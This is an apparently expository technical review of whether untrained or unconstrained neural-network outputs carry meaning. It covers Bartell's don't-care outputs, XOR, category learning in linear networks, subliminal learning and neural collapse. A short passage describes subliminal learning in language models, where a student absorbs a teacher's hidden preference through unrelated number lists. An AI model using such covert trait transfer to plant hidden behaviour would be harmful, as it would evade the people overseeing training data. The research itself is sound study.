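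Early in training, a key similar only in its inputs had more influence than one similar only in its targets, and about as much as one similar in both. Once the error fell below 0.1, the influence of input similarity declined steadily, and that of target similarity overtook it when the error was just above 0.001. The results would therefore have supported Jordan if training had stopped at an error of 0.01, and Hare if it had continued to 0.0002.

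With four training patterns, one of the three targets for the eleventh output is 1, so the base rate alone would give a value of about 0.33. In thoroughly trained networks, the output was above this whenever the key was highly similar in either its inputs or its targets. It was below 0.33 when the key was dissimilar in one respect and neutral or dissimilar in the other. These low values could be a small success in the opposite test, since a dissimilar key has nearly all its bits reversed, but they would also result if the network simply grouped the incomplete pattern with the neutral patterns, which all have the target 0.

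More data weakened the influence of the inputs. With eight patterns, a key with similar targets still had some effect whether or not its inputs were similar, while a key with similar inputs and dissimilar targets had none. Bartell and colleagues then put competing keys into one training set, covering all four combinations of similar and dissimilar inputs and targets. With four keys, the key similar in both inputs and targets had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of the two keys similar in only one. With twelve keys, only those similar in both had any effect, and the output for the other combinations was 0.0. Neither Jordan's explanation nor Hare's alone would have predicted this.

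The linear theory helps explain why the influence of the targets comes late. With fixed features, a correction at one example carries over to another in proportion to the similarity of their features. At first the features come from random weights, so similar inputs have similar features. Training on the other ten outputs has to separate the features of two patterns with nearly identical inputs but different targets, and it can bring the features of patterns with the same targets closer together. The don't-care output then reflects these new similarities.

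### Why XOR reverses the prediction

Bartell and colleagues found that target similarity doesn't eventually decide every case, so matching targets don't always lead to matching features. They trained networks on exclusive or (XOR), a function of two binary inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The networks had two hidden units and ten outputs, all of which had to compute XOR. One output had no target for one input pattern, either 00 or 11, where the right answer is 0.

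When 11 is the input without a target, the other nine outputs have the target 0 there, just as all ten do for 00. Target similarity therefore predicts 0. Of 50 networks, 33 learned the task, and in 30 of those the don't-care output was 1. The hidden units of one such network show how this happens:

| Input | Hidden units | Target of the other nine outputs | Don't-care output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0 | target 0 |
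| 01 | 0, 1 | 1 | target 1 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 1 | target 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 0 | no target, gives 1 |

The nine ordinary outputs must be on when the second hidden unit is on and the first is off. They could do this with weights of 10 from the second unit and −20 from the first, and a constant of −5. Their raw values are then −5 for input 00, 5 for inputs 01 and 10, and −15 for input 11.

The don't-care output never has a target while the first hidden unit is on. Each weight's update is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the weight from the first unit gets almost no correction once the hidden units have settled into this pattern. If that weight is close to zero, the same weight of 10 and constant of −5 give a raw value of 5 for 11, which the output unit turns into nearly 1. The output has learned to be on whenever the second unit is on, which is consistent with all of its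 training data.

Input similarity explains the result where target similarity fails, since 11 shares a bit with both 01 and 10 but none with 00. XOR and its extensions to more inputs separate the two explanations as sharply as possible, because flipping any single input bit reverses the target. Bartell and colleagues report similar results for the three-bit and four-bit versions, and for networks with more hidden units.

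Another reason may be that the nine ordinary outputs all compute the same function. Together they constrain the hidden units along only one direction, so 00 and 11 can have very different hidden states and still produce the same nine outputs. In the main experiment, the ten known targets were random bits, and matching them all left much less room for the features to differ.

Adding a second hidden layer of four units allows the network to compute XOR first and then give 00 and 11 the same code. The loss doesn't require this, and only some networks did it, so inputs with matching targets could get matching values at the don't-care output but didn't always. Of the 74 networks that learned the task, 42 gave 0 at that output, 22 gave 1 and 10 gave something in between.

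### Category structure in deep linear networks

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a model in which the influence of the targets can be calculated exactly. A network with a hidden layer of units that only form weighted sums learns which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. The inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so the canary's input is no more like the salmon's than like the oak's. If something the network learns about the canary spreads to the salmon, input similarity cannot be the reason.

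Saxe and colleagues split the table of items and properties into modes with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Each mode is a distinction, such as animals against plants, that links a group of items to a group of properties. Its singular value $s$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. With a small initial strength $\epsilon$, the network learns a mode in a time of about

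$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Strong modes therefore come first, and in tables that follow a family tree the strong modes are the broad distinctions. The features of item $i$ are its positions on all the modes learned so far, $h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$, where $v_i^\alpha$ is the item's position on mode $\alpha$ and $a_\alpha$ grows from nearly zero to $s_\alpha$.

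Suppose the network now learns a new fact, that item $i$ has property $x$, and nobody states whether any other item has it. The output for property $x$ is a don't-care output with a single target. If only the weights leading to this output change, its value for another item $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{h_j\cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

A small example shows the effect. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one further property of its own. The modes are what all four have in common ($s \approx 2.65$), animals against plants ($s \approx 1.73$), canary against salmon ($s = 1$) and oak against rose ($s = 1$). Suppose the network learns that the canary has property $x$, and does so at different stages of its earlier training:

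| Modes already learned | Value for the salmon | Value for the oak and the rose |
|---|---|---|
| Common properties only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animals against plants | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The new property first spreads to everything, then mainly to the other animal, and finally less strongly even to that animal. Children's generalizations also tend to become more specific with age, which Saxe and colleagues set out to explain. In a network without a hidden layer, the feature vectors in the formula would be the inputs themselves, so the new property would not spread at all if the inputs were uncorrelated.

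This is the strongest theoretical case that outputs without targets carry meaning. The value for the salmon reflects a category that the network learned from other properties, and that category could not have come from resemblance between the inputs. If the table grouped the canary with the oak, property $x$ would spread to the oak. The theory also explains why the result need not depend on the seed. Two networks that start from small weights develop different individual features but nearly identical similarities between items, and the formula uses only the similarities.

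The result rests on several assumptions. The network is linear, so it cannot learn XOR, the task on which target similarity failed. Learning is also assumed to be slow and to start from small random weights. Two networks that start from large weights can compute the same outputs and still have different similarities between items, so the same new fact would spread differently in each. The formula also assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed while the new weights form. It gives the smallest weights that fit the new fact, which gradient descent reaches when the new weights start at zero.

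The assumption about inputs is the furthest from practice. In photographs, a canary looks more like a robin than like an oak, and its properties are also closer to a robin's. A don't-care output that responds similarly to canaries and robins could be following their similarity in either appearance or properties.

### Items that have no targets at all

In both of these studies, the item that lacked a target at one output had targets at the others, and training on those targets could change its features. An item held out of training has no targets of its own. Collell and Moens (2018) examined this case in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?* Their networks take a vector (a list of numbers) that represents an image and predict the vector that represents the corresponding word or passage, or the reverse. Every training item has a target at every output, so the unconstrained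 outputs are those for held-out items.

To find out whether the predicted vectors resemble the inputs or the targets, Collell and Moens compared neighbours. If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are dog, tiger and lion in one space and mouse, tiger and lion in another, the spaces share two of the three. For $N$ items with $K$ neighbours each, the mean nearest neighbour overlap is

$$\text{mNNO}^K(V,Z) = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|NN^K(v_i)\cap NN^K(z_i)\right|$$

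where $NN^K(v_i)$ is the set of the $K$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the space $V$, and $NN^K(z_i)$ the corresponding set in $Z$. An overlap of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both spaces. The main results use ten neighbours, and using five or thirty made no visible difference.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection from which they took 9,251 words with averaged image vectors, the predicted text vectors shared far more neighbours with the images than with the correct text vectors. The following results for held-out items come from networks with one hidden layer, with image vectors from ResNet, a standard image classifier:

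| Data and direction | Overlap with inputs | Overlap with targets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, image to text | 0.622 | 0.273 |
| ImageNet, text to image | 0.354 | 0.270 |
| IAPR TC-12 (captioned photographs), image to text | 0.336 | 0.219 |
| IAPR TC-12, text to image | 0.413 | 0.225 |
| Wikipedia sections, image to text | 0.269 | 0.161 |
| Wikipedia sections, text to image | 0.521 | 0.156 |

The outputs also resembled the inputs more than the targets with image vectors from another classifier, with linear mappings, with three or five hidden layers and with two other loss functions. The margin ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 across these six cases. The overlap with the targets was still well above chance, since unrelated vectors among the 693 held-out Wikipedia sections would share only about 1.4 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. Some of that overlap may come from the inputs, because similar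 pictures often accompany similar text.

On the held-out items, the overlap with the targets stayed below the overlap with the inputs throughout training. On the training items, the overlap with the targets would exceed the overlap with the inputs if the error reached zero, because the predicted vectors would then equal the targets. But even there, the overlap with the targets became reasonably large only when the error was close to zero. The crossover that Bartell's group found with longer training thus depends on the item having some targets of its own.

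Collell and Moens attribute the result to continuity and to missing information. A network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs, and an image doesn't contain everything a text vector encodes. The prediction is computed entirely from the input, but part of the target may be impossible to predict from it. Even a very good network's outputs could therefore stay closer to its inputs than to the targets, so a low overlap with the targets doesn't mean the network has learned little.

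As a baseline, they passed word and image vectors through networks with random weights and 2,048 outputs. They checked how well the similarities between the outputs matched human ratings of word pairs, averaging over ten sets of random weights. For GloVe word vectors, the correlation with ratings in the MEN collection was 0.801 before the untrained network and 0.795 after it. When they measured similarity by the angle between vectors, the correlation never fell by more than about 0.03 across six collections of ratings and both kinds of vector. The theory predicts this result for a wide random layer.

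The untrained networks thus passed a test of similarity to human judgement because their inputs, which came from other trained models, already carried the meaning. In earlier work with a colleague, Collell and Moens found that visual vectors predicted from words matched human judgements of similarity even better than the targets, the original visual vectors, did. Someone who saw only the predicted vectors might think the mapping had revealed something about vision, when their structure came from text.

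### Codes for classes the network never saw

Classifiers can also be tested on whole classes that were missing from the training data and so had no targets. Instead of giving each class its own output, designers can assign each class a pattern across many outputs, called an output code. For example, cats might have the code 1100 and dogs 1010. If tigers were missing from the training data, they have no assigned code, but the network still produces a pattern for every photograph of a tiger. If these patterns are consistent and differ from those for other unseen classes, they can serve as a code for tigers.

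Gutstein, Fuentes and Freudenthal (2010), in *Latent learning in deep neural nets*, used this effect to distinguish handwritten numerals. They borrowed the term "latent learning" from psychology, where it means learning that happens without reinforcement for a task and shows only when the task arises. Their network was a slightly modified LeNet-5, an early image classifier that applies the same small filters across an image. For comparison, they used a simple classification method based on group means.

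*The effects of output codes on transfer learning in a deep convolutional neural net* (2017) compares codes whose bits have no assigned meaning, and tracks the codes for unseen classes during training. At first, these codes separated the unseen classes increasingly well. Later, they stopped improving or got worse, even as the network kept improving on its training classes. The early improvement is evidence that training contributed something, since similarities already in the photographs would have been available from the start.

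The later decline fits the account in terms of features, because training removes differences that don't help to separate the known classes, and some of those differences may distinguish two unseen ones. Longer training also strengthened the influence of the targets in Bartell's networks, but those targets included ten bits about the pattern in question, whereas here the targets include nothing about an unseen class. Even a consistent code has passed only a decoding test, because a network could reliably produce 1101 for tigers without any of the four bits standing for a property of tigers.

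Some designers assign each output a meaning, such as "has stripes" or "lives in water", so that the network can recognize an unseen class from its description. Whether training constrains all of these outputs depends on the loss. Morgado and Vasconcelos (2017) point out that some methods supervise only the part of the space of these outputs that the training classes account for. Suppose there are 100 outputs and 40 training classes, and each class's score is the dot product of the outputs with that class's description. The scores then depend on at most 40 independent combinations of the outputs. The other 60 or more do not affect the loss, even though each output has an intended meaning.

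If two unseen classes differ mainly in those combinations, the network has not been trained to tell them apart, and its outputs there come from random weights applied to trained features. Methods that supervise every property separately avoid this gap, but Morgado and Vasconcelos note that these methods cannot model how the properties are correlated. Their own network combines the two forms of supervision.

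## Can outputs that were never trained carry knowledge of the task?

The codes for unseen classes came from outputs that had been trained on other classes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested outputs that had no targets for any input. They trained a digit classifier with three spare outputs, then trained a second network to copy only those three. The second network could then recognize digits, although it was trained without digits or labels.

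The usual name for training one network to reproduce another's outputs is distillation. The network that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the network that copies them is the student. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait or skill of the teacher that has no obvious connection with the outputs it copies. Kitkana and Arora repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds, in five steps:

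1. The experimenters create a network with random weights, 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs are digit logits and three are spare. The teacher and the student both start as exact copies of this network.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, with a cross-entropy loss that uses only the ten digit logits.
3. The experimenters generate 60,000 images of random noise and run the teacher on them. A softmax turns the three spare outputs for each image into probabilities.
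4. The student trains on the noise images, and its loss measures how far its own three probabilities are from the teacher's.
5. The experimenters test the student on 10,000 real digits and take the highest of its ten digit logits as its answer.

The student classified 55.28 percent of the digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent depending on the seed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) put accuracy in the original experiment at over 50 percent.

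The student's loss doesn't depend on its digit logits, so the head that computes them keeps its initial random weights. The digit logits are therefore untrained outputs computed from trained features, and they give the right digit more than half the time. The student also had little to learn from. Each noise image supplied three probabilities that add up to one, so only two of them were independent. That makes 120,000 independent numbers across all the noise images, compared with about 270,000 weights in the network.

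Li and colleagues used a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, but gave it 20 spare outputs. Their teacher reached 96.4 percent, and they tested several kinds of student:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trains | 73.11% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, only the spare head trains | 8.37% |
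| No training | 8.37% |

The last two figures had to be equal because the digit logits depend on the hidden layer and the digit head, and neither changed in either case. Comparing the first and third rows is more informative, because the student's training differed between them only in the starting weights.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared ordinary networks with simulated quantum ones, using six spare outputs. In ordinary networks with hidden layers of 4 to 128 units, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy at every width except the smallest, where the teacher was weak.

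### One step of the teacher and one of the student

Li and colleagues explain the transfer with a calculation for a single training step. For example, suppose a network has one feature, and its logit for "seven" has weight 0.5 on that feature while its spare output has weight −0.8. When the teacher trains on a seven, gradient descent moves the feature in proportion to the logit's weight, so with all step sizes set to 1, the feature rises by 0.5. The teacher's spare output then changes by 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4.

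The student starts with the same weights, and its spare output is now 0.4 too high. Gradient descent moves its feature by −0.8 × −0.4 = 0.32, which raises its logit for "seven" by 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. The negative weight appears twice in this calculation, so its sign cancels. If the student's spare output had weight 0.8 instead, the sign wouldn't cancel, so its feature would move by −0.32 and its logit for "seven" would fall by 0.16. This ignores the fact that the two networks' spare outputs would also have started at different values.

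The calculation for a whole network has the same form. Let $x$ be a digit image, $u$ a noise image and $e$ the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit logits at $x$. By the earlier formula for untrained outputs, one teacher step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta_T$ changes its spare outputs on $u$ by $-\eta_T\,W_h\,K_g(u,x)\,W_z^\top e$, where $W_z$ is now the digit head and $W_h$ the spare head. The student hasn't moved yet, so with a squared-error loss its error on $u$ is minus this change. One step to reduce that error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's digit logits on $x$ by

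$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\,\underbrace{W_z K_g(x,u) W_h^\top}_{M}\;\underbrace{W_h K_g(u,x) W_z^\top}_{M^\top}\,e$$

The second matrix is the transpose of the first because both networks have the same weights and $K_g(u,x)$ is the transpose of $K_g(x,u)$. $M^\top$ carries the teacher's error from the digit logits to the spare outputs, and $M$ carries it back. Li and colleagues call the product $MM^\top$ a chained kernel. The student's loss on the digit changes by approximately

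$$e\cdot\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\,\lVert M^\top e\rVert^2$$

which is never positive. So the student's step cannot make it worse at this digit, to a first approximation, and normally makes it better. If the student has other starting weights, the product is $M_S M_T^\top$, with one matrix from each network, and its effect on the loss can have either sign.

The guarantee is weak when $M$ is close to zero. $M$ shrinks as the hidden layers widen under standard scaling, for the same reason that spare outputs stop moving. The transfer should therefore disappear with a fixed set of noise images. These digit experiments don't test that prediction well, because none of the networks had a hidden layer wider than 256 units.

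The number of spare outputs also matters. $M$ has one column for each spare output, so with three of them $MM^\top$ has rank at most three. Copying them on one noise image can therefore change the ten digit logits of any given image along at most three independent directions. Li and colleagues varied the number of spare outputs from 1 to 100. Accuracy rose sharply over the first few, levelled off somewhere between five and ten, and never rose above about 83 percent.

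This limit applies to one noise image at a time. Each image activates a different set of hidden units, so each has its own $K_g$ and $M$, and together the images can cover more directions than any single image can. Zhang and Chen's student copied six outputs on 102,400 noise images, which gives 614,400 constraints on a network with 102,544 weights. Using a linear approximation around the shared starting weights, Zhang and Chen calculated that the part of the teacher's weight change recoverable from these constraints had about 97 percent of the length of the full change. Along the direction that matters for recognizing digits, the figure was 93 percent. A few outputs can therefore reveal nearly all of the teacher's weight change if the inputs are varied enough.

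### What remains unproved for many steps

Real teachers and students take hundreds of steps, so Li and colleagues extend their argument by splitting the change in the student's logits on an image $x$ into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's steps on $x$ itself and keeps the form $MM^\top$. The second comes from the change in both networks' weights since the start, which breaks the exact match between $M$ and its transpose. The third comes from the teacher's steps on other images. Li and colleagues treat the second and third parts as noise that averages out over time, but they don't prove that it does.

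That assumption is hard to accept for the third part. A classifier recognizes a new seven because it has learned from other sevens, so the effects of other images should not average to zero. The accuracy figures also come from test images, which the teacher never trained on. For those images, the part with a guaranteed sign is missing, so the student's success must come from the part assumed to be noise.

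Cloud and colleagues proved that the student's first training step never moves its weights away from the teacher's, whichever images it trains on. In Zhang and Chen's notation, $\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in the teacher's weights, and the matrix $J$ lists how strongly each weight affects each spare output on each noise image. The student's first step is proportional to $J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$, so its dot product with the teacher's change is proportional to $\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. If the teacher has taken one small step on its whole training set, the student's first step also lowers the loss the teacher was trained on.

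But this result covers only the student's first step. $J$ changes as the student moves, and once the teacher is far from the start, many different weight changes could produce similar spare outputs. Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate to move it further. The student's accuracy first improved, as the teacher became better at the task, and then declined.

Kitkana and Arora checked the later steps directly. At each step, they compared the student's update for copying the spare outputs with the update that would best improve its digit classification. The cosine between the two updates was positive on 78 percent of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075. Unrelated directions in a space with 270,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative, so the agreement was small but fairly consistent.

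They then removed any part of the copying update that would have improved digit classification. The student still copied the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10.14 percent. The weak agreement was therefore necessary for the transfer. However, the intervention left in place any update that made digit classification worse, which may be why the student's loss on digits rose markedly instead of staying the same.

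A gentler intervention had little effect. Kitkana and Arora penalized the student for moving its spare outputs away from their initial values. They applied the penalty at full strength during the first pass through the data, then gradually reduced it. The student's final accuracy was still 48.97 percent.

### What information do the spare outputs contain?

The noise images contain no digits, so the student cannot learn from them how the spare outputs respond to a seven or a three. But matching the teacher's spare outputs on noise can change the student's weights in much the same way that training changed the teacher's. Because both networks started from the same weights, a similar change gives the student some of the teacher's ability. On this reading, the spare outputs on noise reflect how training changed the teacher's weights and do not represent digits.

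Li and colleagues' comparison of inputs supports this reading. Real digits worked less well than either of two kinds of noise, though they should have been the best images on which to copy the teacher if the useful information were in its responses to digits. Digits with shuffled pixels and a single constant image did worse still or failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise activating the hidden layer in more varied ways, which reveals more of the weights. They also argue that the kernel $K_g$ is close to zero for structured inputs. That can hardly explain the result for real digits, because two digit images share many bright pixels, so an update on one should strongly affect the other.

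Zhang and Chen found that ordinary outputs on ordinary inputs can reveal much less. They trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then made a teacher confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same trained network and copied only the teacher's digit logits, on real digits. With four hidden units, it made the same mistake at about 41 percent of the teacher's rate. The proportion was lower with wider layers and practically zero in small convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across the image. The hidden task was different, so the comparison with the spare outputs is loose, but the result shows that starting from the same network is not enough by itself for the student to pick up what the teacher learned.

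Students with different starting weights could have failed to classify digits even if copying had given them features that separate sevens from threes. Each student has its own random digit head, which never trains, so nothing would have linked sevens to the logit that the experimenters read as "seven". A fairer test would use labels to fit a new digit head to the student's features, then compare its accuracy with that of a head fitted the same way to an untrained network. Li and colleagues report only the accuracy of the student's original logits.

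A related test would be to train a simple probe to predict the digit directly from the teacher's three spare outputs. None of these papers reports such a test. The probe would probably beat chance, since a random head seldom removes all the separation between classes.

A good result would still not show that the spare outputs are special, because a fresh random head on the same features would do equally well on average. The spare head's weights play no part in the teacher's training, so the experimenters could add the spare outputs after the teacher had learned the digits. A student with the same head and the same starting weights as the teacher would learn from them just as well. The teacher's knowledge of the digits is in its hidden layers, and the spare outputs only let the student recover the changes that training made there.

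### Whether language models learn in the same way

In the best-known language-model version, a teacher told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues found that most of this effect comes from a steering vector, a fixed vector that the student learns to add to its internal activations. In the digit network, adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing the constants (biases) in its units. When Blank and colleagues let a student change only these biases, its accuracy stayed near 10 percent. The digit effect therefore requires changes to the weights that multiply the inputs, and a steering vector doesn't explain it.

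The two effects also depend differently on the optimizer. Blank and colleagues could produce the language-model effect only with Adam and similar optimizers, although they mention another group that produced it with plain gradient descent. Digit students learn under plain gradient descent, and according to Cloud and colleagues, a single step is enough for some transfer.

Evidence conflicts on whether transfer between language models requires the same starting weights. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a student identical to the original teacher model named cats in 67.7 percent of its answers, up from 2.0 percent. For students of other sizes from the same model family, the rate changed by less than four percentage points. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

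*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests how both could be true. It argues that teacher and student need similar internal structures, and that they need to start from the same initialization only if training on similar data doesn't produce those structures. Two language models trained on similar text may well develop some of the same structure, and their outputs are scores for actual words. The spare outputs of two digit networks aren't assigned to anything comparable.

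The language-model results resemble the digit case in one respect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to map inputs to lists of four numbers and had it continue unrelated sequences of words. A student learned part of the mapping if it trained to match the teacher's full set of scores for the next word, but not if it trained only on the words the teacher produced. The exact scores evidently carried information that was missing from the text.

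### Splits within a class

A loss can also constrain the sum of several outputs without fixing their individual values. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, gave each class several logits, one for each of its subclasses. A softmax over all the logits gives each subclass a probability. A class's probability is the sum of its subclass probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss depends only on this sum. If the right class has two subclasses, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.4.

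Training still affects the split. If $P_k$ is the probability of one subclass of the right class and $p$ the total for that class, one step of gradient descent pushes the logit of the subclass up in proportion to

$$P_k\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If two subclasses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the larger gets four times the push of the smaller. Early differences therefore tend to grow, and one subclass can take over the class. Müller and colleagues observed that subclasses could "die" during training.

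The experimenters tested whether the splits had meaning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They merged airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer into one class, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks into the other. The network had five logits per class but was trained only on the two merged labels. After training, the experimenters paired the subclasses with the original categories to get the best match. The subclasses matched the original categories for 39.3 percent of images, compared with 20 percent for a network that always gets the class right and picks the subclass at random.

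Müller and colleagues added a contrastive loss to make the network use all its subclasses. The loss compares each photograph's standardized logits with those of the other photographs in the same batch, and it falls as those logits become less alike. Usage rose from the equivalent of about 3.7 equally common subclasses to about 9.1 out of ten. The match with the original categories rose to 64.6 percent on average, and to 70.2 percent in the best of three runs. Most errors in that run were confusions among cats, birds and deer.

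The contrastive loss rewards differences between photographs but doesn't determine which photographs belong together, so the split into recognizable categories must come from the photographs, the architecture and the two merged labels. The photographs may contribute most of it, since an earlier method that used no labels had reached 57.6 percent. Müller and colleagues don't report the match for an untrained network with the same head, which would help separate these sources. The number of subclasses also happened to equal the number of hidden categories. On photographs of celebrities labelled male or female, with ten subclasses per class, only some subclasses corresponded to a recorded attribute such as blond hair.

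These subclasses were useful to a student with a different architecture, unlike the spare outputs in the digit experiment. The student trained on the photographs using both the merged labels and the teacher's subclass probabilities. It matched the original categories 68.3 percent of the time, nearly as often as its teacher. This worked without the teacher's starting weights because both networks processed the same photographs, and the teacher's outputs indicated which ones were similar.

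Müller and colleagues also ran a version with handwritten digits in which the student never received the class. The two classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, with each digit as a subclass. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities within each class, using a separate softmax for each, so its loss never compared the two classes. It still chose the wrong class for only 2.06 percent of the digits, compared with 1.57 percent for a student trained on the class labels.

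The conservation of summed weights may explain this result. With each softmax, direct updates to the head barely change the sum of the group's five logits, so one logit can rise mainly if the others in its group fall. Suppose that for a "3" the teacher puts most of the first group's probability on one output but spreads the second group's more evenly. The student might then produce the logits 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2 in the first group and 2, 0, 0, −1 and −1 in the second. Each set sums to zero, but a softmax over all ten logits gives the first group more than 99 percent of the probability.

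## Is the negative of a class score the opposite of that class?

Training on a photograph of a teapot, a dog or a truck lowers the network's cat score. These photographs need only lack a cat, so a low cat score means "not a cat" and doesn't specify what the photograph shows instead. Training also does little to make the score extremely low, because the downward push from a photograph of another class is proportional to the probability the network gives to "cat" and fades as that probability approaches zero. Very negative class scores are therefore unconstrained by training, and an image that produces one might show an opposite of the class, an unrelated object or nothing recognizable.

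### The reverse of a class vector in an ideal classifier

For one idealized kind of classifier, the question has a geometric answer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after they stopped making errors on the training photographs. The features and the head approached an arrangement they named neural collapse. The features of the training photographs in each class converged to their mean. The class means, measured from the average of all the classes, converged to equal lengths, with the same angle between every pair. Each class's head weights came to point in the same direction as its mean.

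This arrangement is a simplex. For two classes it consists of two opposite points on a line, for three the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for four the corners of a tetrahedron. If $m_1, \dots, m_C$ are the class vectors for $C$ classes, scaled to length 1, the dot product of any two is $-1/(C-1)$. The squared length of their sum contains $C$ products of a vector with itself and $C(C-1)$ products of different vectors:

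$$\Big\lVert \sum_i m_i \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\cdot\frac{-1}{C-1} = 0$$

The class vectors therefore add up to zero, and moving one of them to the other side gives

$$-m_k = \sum_{j\neq k} m_j$$

The reverse of a class vector is the sum of all the others, with equal weights. An image whose features lay exactly there would get a score of −1 for class $k$ and the same score, $1/(C-1)$, for every other class:

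| Number of classes | Score of each other class | Angle between the reverse and each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0° |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 | 0.11 | 83.6° |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 89.94° |

The "opposite" of a cat depends on which other classes the designers included. In a classifier of cats and dogs, the reverse of "cat" is "dog". If we add trucks, the reverse moves to a point midway between dogs and trucks, where there are no training photographs. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the reverse is almost perpendicular to each of the other 999, which all get the same score. Moving further in the same direction raises all 999 scores equally, so no class comes out ahead.

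The equal angles in a simplex rule out opposite pairs when there are more than two classes. A thousand vectors could also add up to zero by forming 500 exactly opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others. But according to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), cross-entropy loss is lowest for the simplex when all classes have equally many examples. A simplex of $C$ classes needs at least $C-1$ features, so the standard classifier ResNet-18, which has 512, cannot form one for 1,000 classes.

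The positive end of a class vector is easier to interpret than the negative end. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses the head weights of trained classifiers as prototypes of their classes, because under neural collapse they point towards the class means. Training photographs lie near a prototype, but under collapse with more than two classes, none lie near its negative.

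### Do wrong-class scores follow meaning?

Complete collapse would also make all the wrong classes tie on ordinary training photographs. With features at $m_k$, every wrong class gets the score $-1/(C-1)$, so no two classes are more easily confused than any other two, as Papyan and colleagues point out. Real classifiers do rank the wrong classes. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean give the example of a photograph of a BMW, to which a network gives a very low probability of being a garbage truck and a many times lower one of being a carrot. They trained small networks to reproduce a large network's probabilities because the ranking of the wrong answers shows how the large network generalizes. The label "BMW" doesn't specify this ranking, and the ideal geometry ties all the wrong classes, so any information in the ranking comes from departures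 from that geometry.

Papyan and colleagues measured how these departures shrink in three types of network trained on seven image collections. As training continued past zero error, the angles between class vectors became more nearly equal, and their cosines approached $-1/(C-1)$. But Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping normally used to vary the photographs. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training pipelines do not enforce the collapse in practice, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that it also depends on the optimizer. The collapse applies to the training photographs, and Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that it failed when they tested a ResNet-18 on new ones.

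Several groups have compared the remaining differences between classes with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "bulldog" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained a large network on ImageNet with the same settings as Papyan and colleagues and found only moderate convergence towards collapse. A map of the class means still showed the WordNet hierarchy in the last epoch (a full pass through the training data), although it had been fading. The correlation between distances in the features and distances in WordNet rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 around the middle of training and then declined.

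Broad categories appeared first. One network took 6 epochs to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy at telling animals, artifacts and everything else apart, but 64 epochs to do the same for three random groups of classes of the same sizes. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for linear networks, but their targets included properties that several items share. ImageNet labels make every pair of classes equally different, so the hierarchy must come from the photographs and the way the network processes them. Malashin and colleagues expect that a larger network, trained for longer, would collapse completely. If so, the semantic structure in the class means is temporary, and training ended for most networks in use before it disappeared.

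Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, measured the angles between class vectors in the heads of six networks, each trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The match between these vectors' similarities and the classes' similarities in WordNet rose mostly within the first 25 of 400 epochs, dipped slightly and then held steady. Vectors for animals became more similar to each other, as did vectors for artifacts. The index of this match is a cosine between two tables of numbers between 0 and 1, which is high even for unrelated tables, so the rise is more informative than the level. They also ranked the classes by closeness to the right answer in WordNet, and the networks' wrong answers came on average about a quarter of the way down the list. A random wrong answer would come about halfway down.

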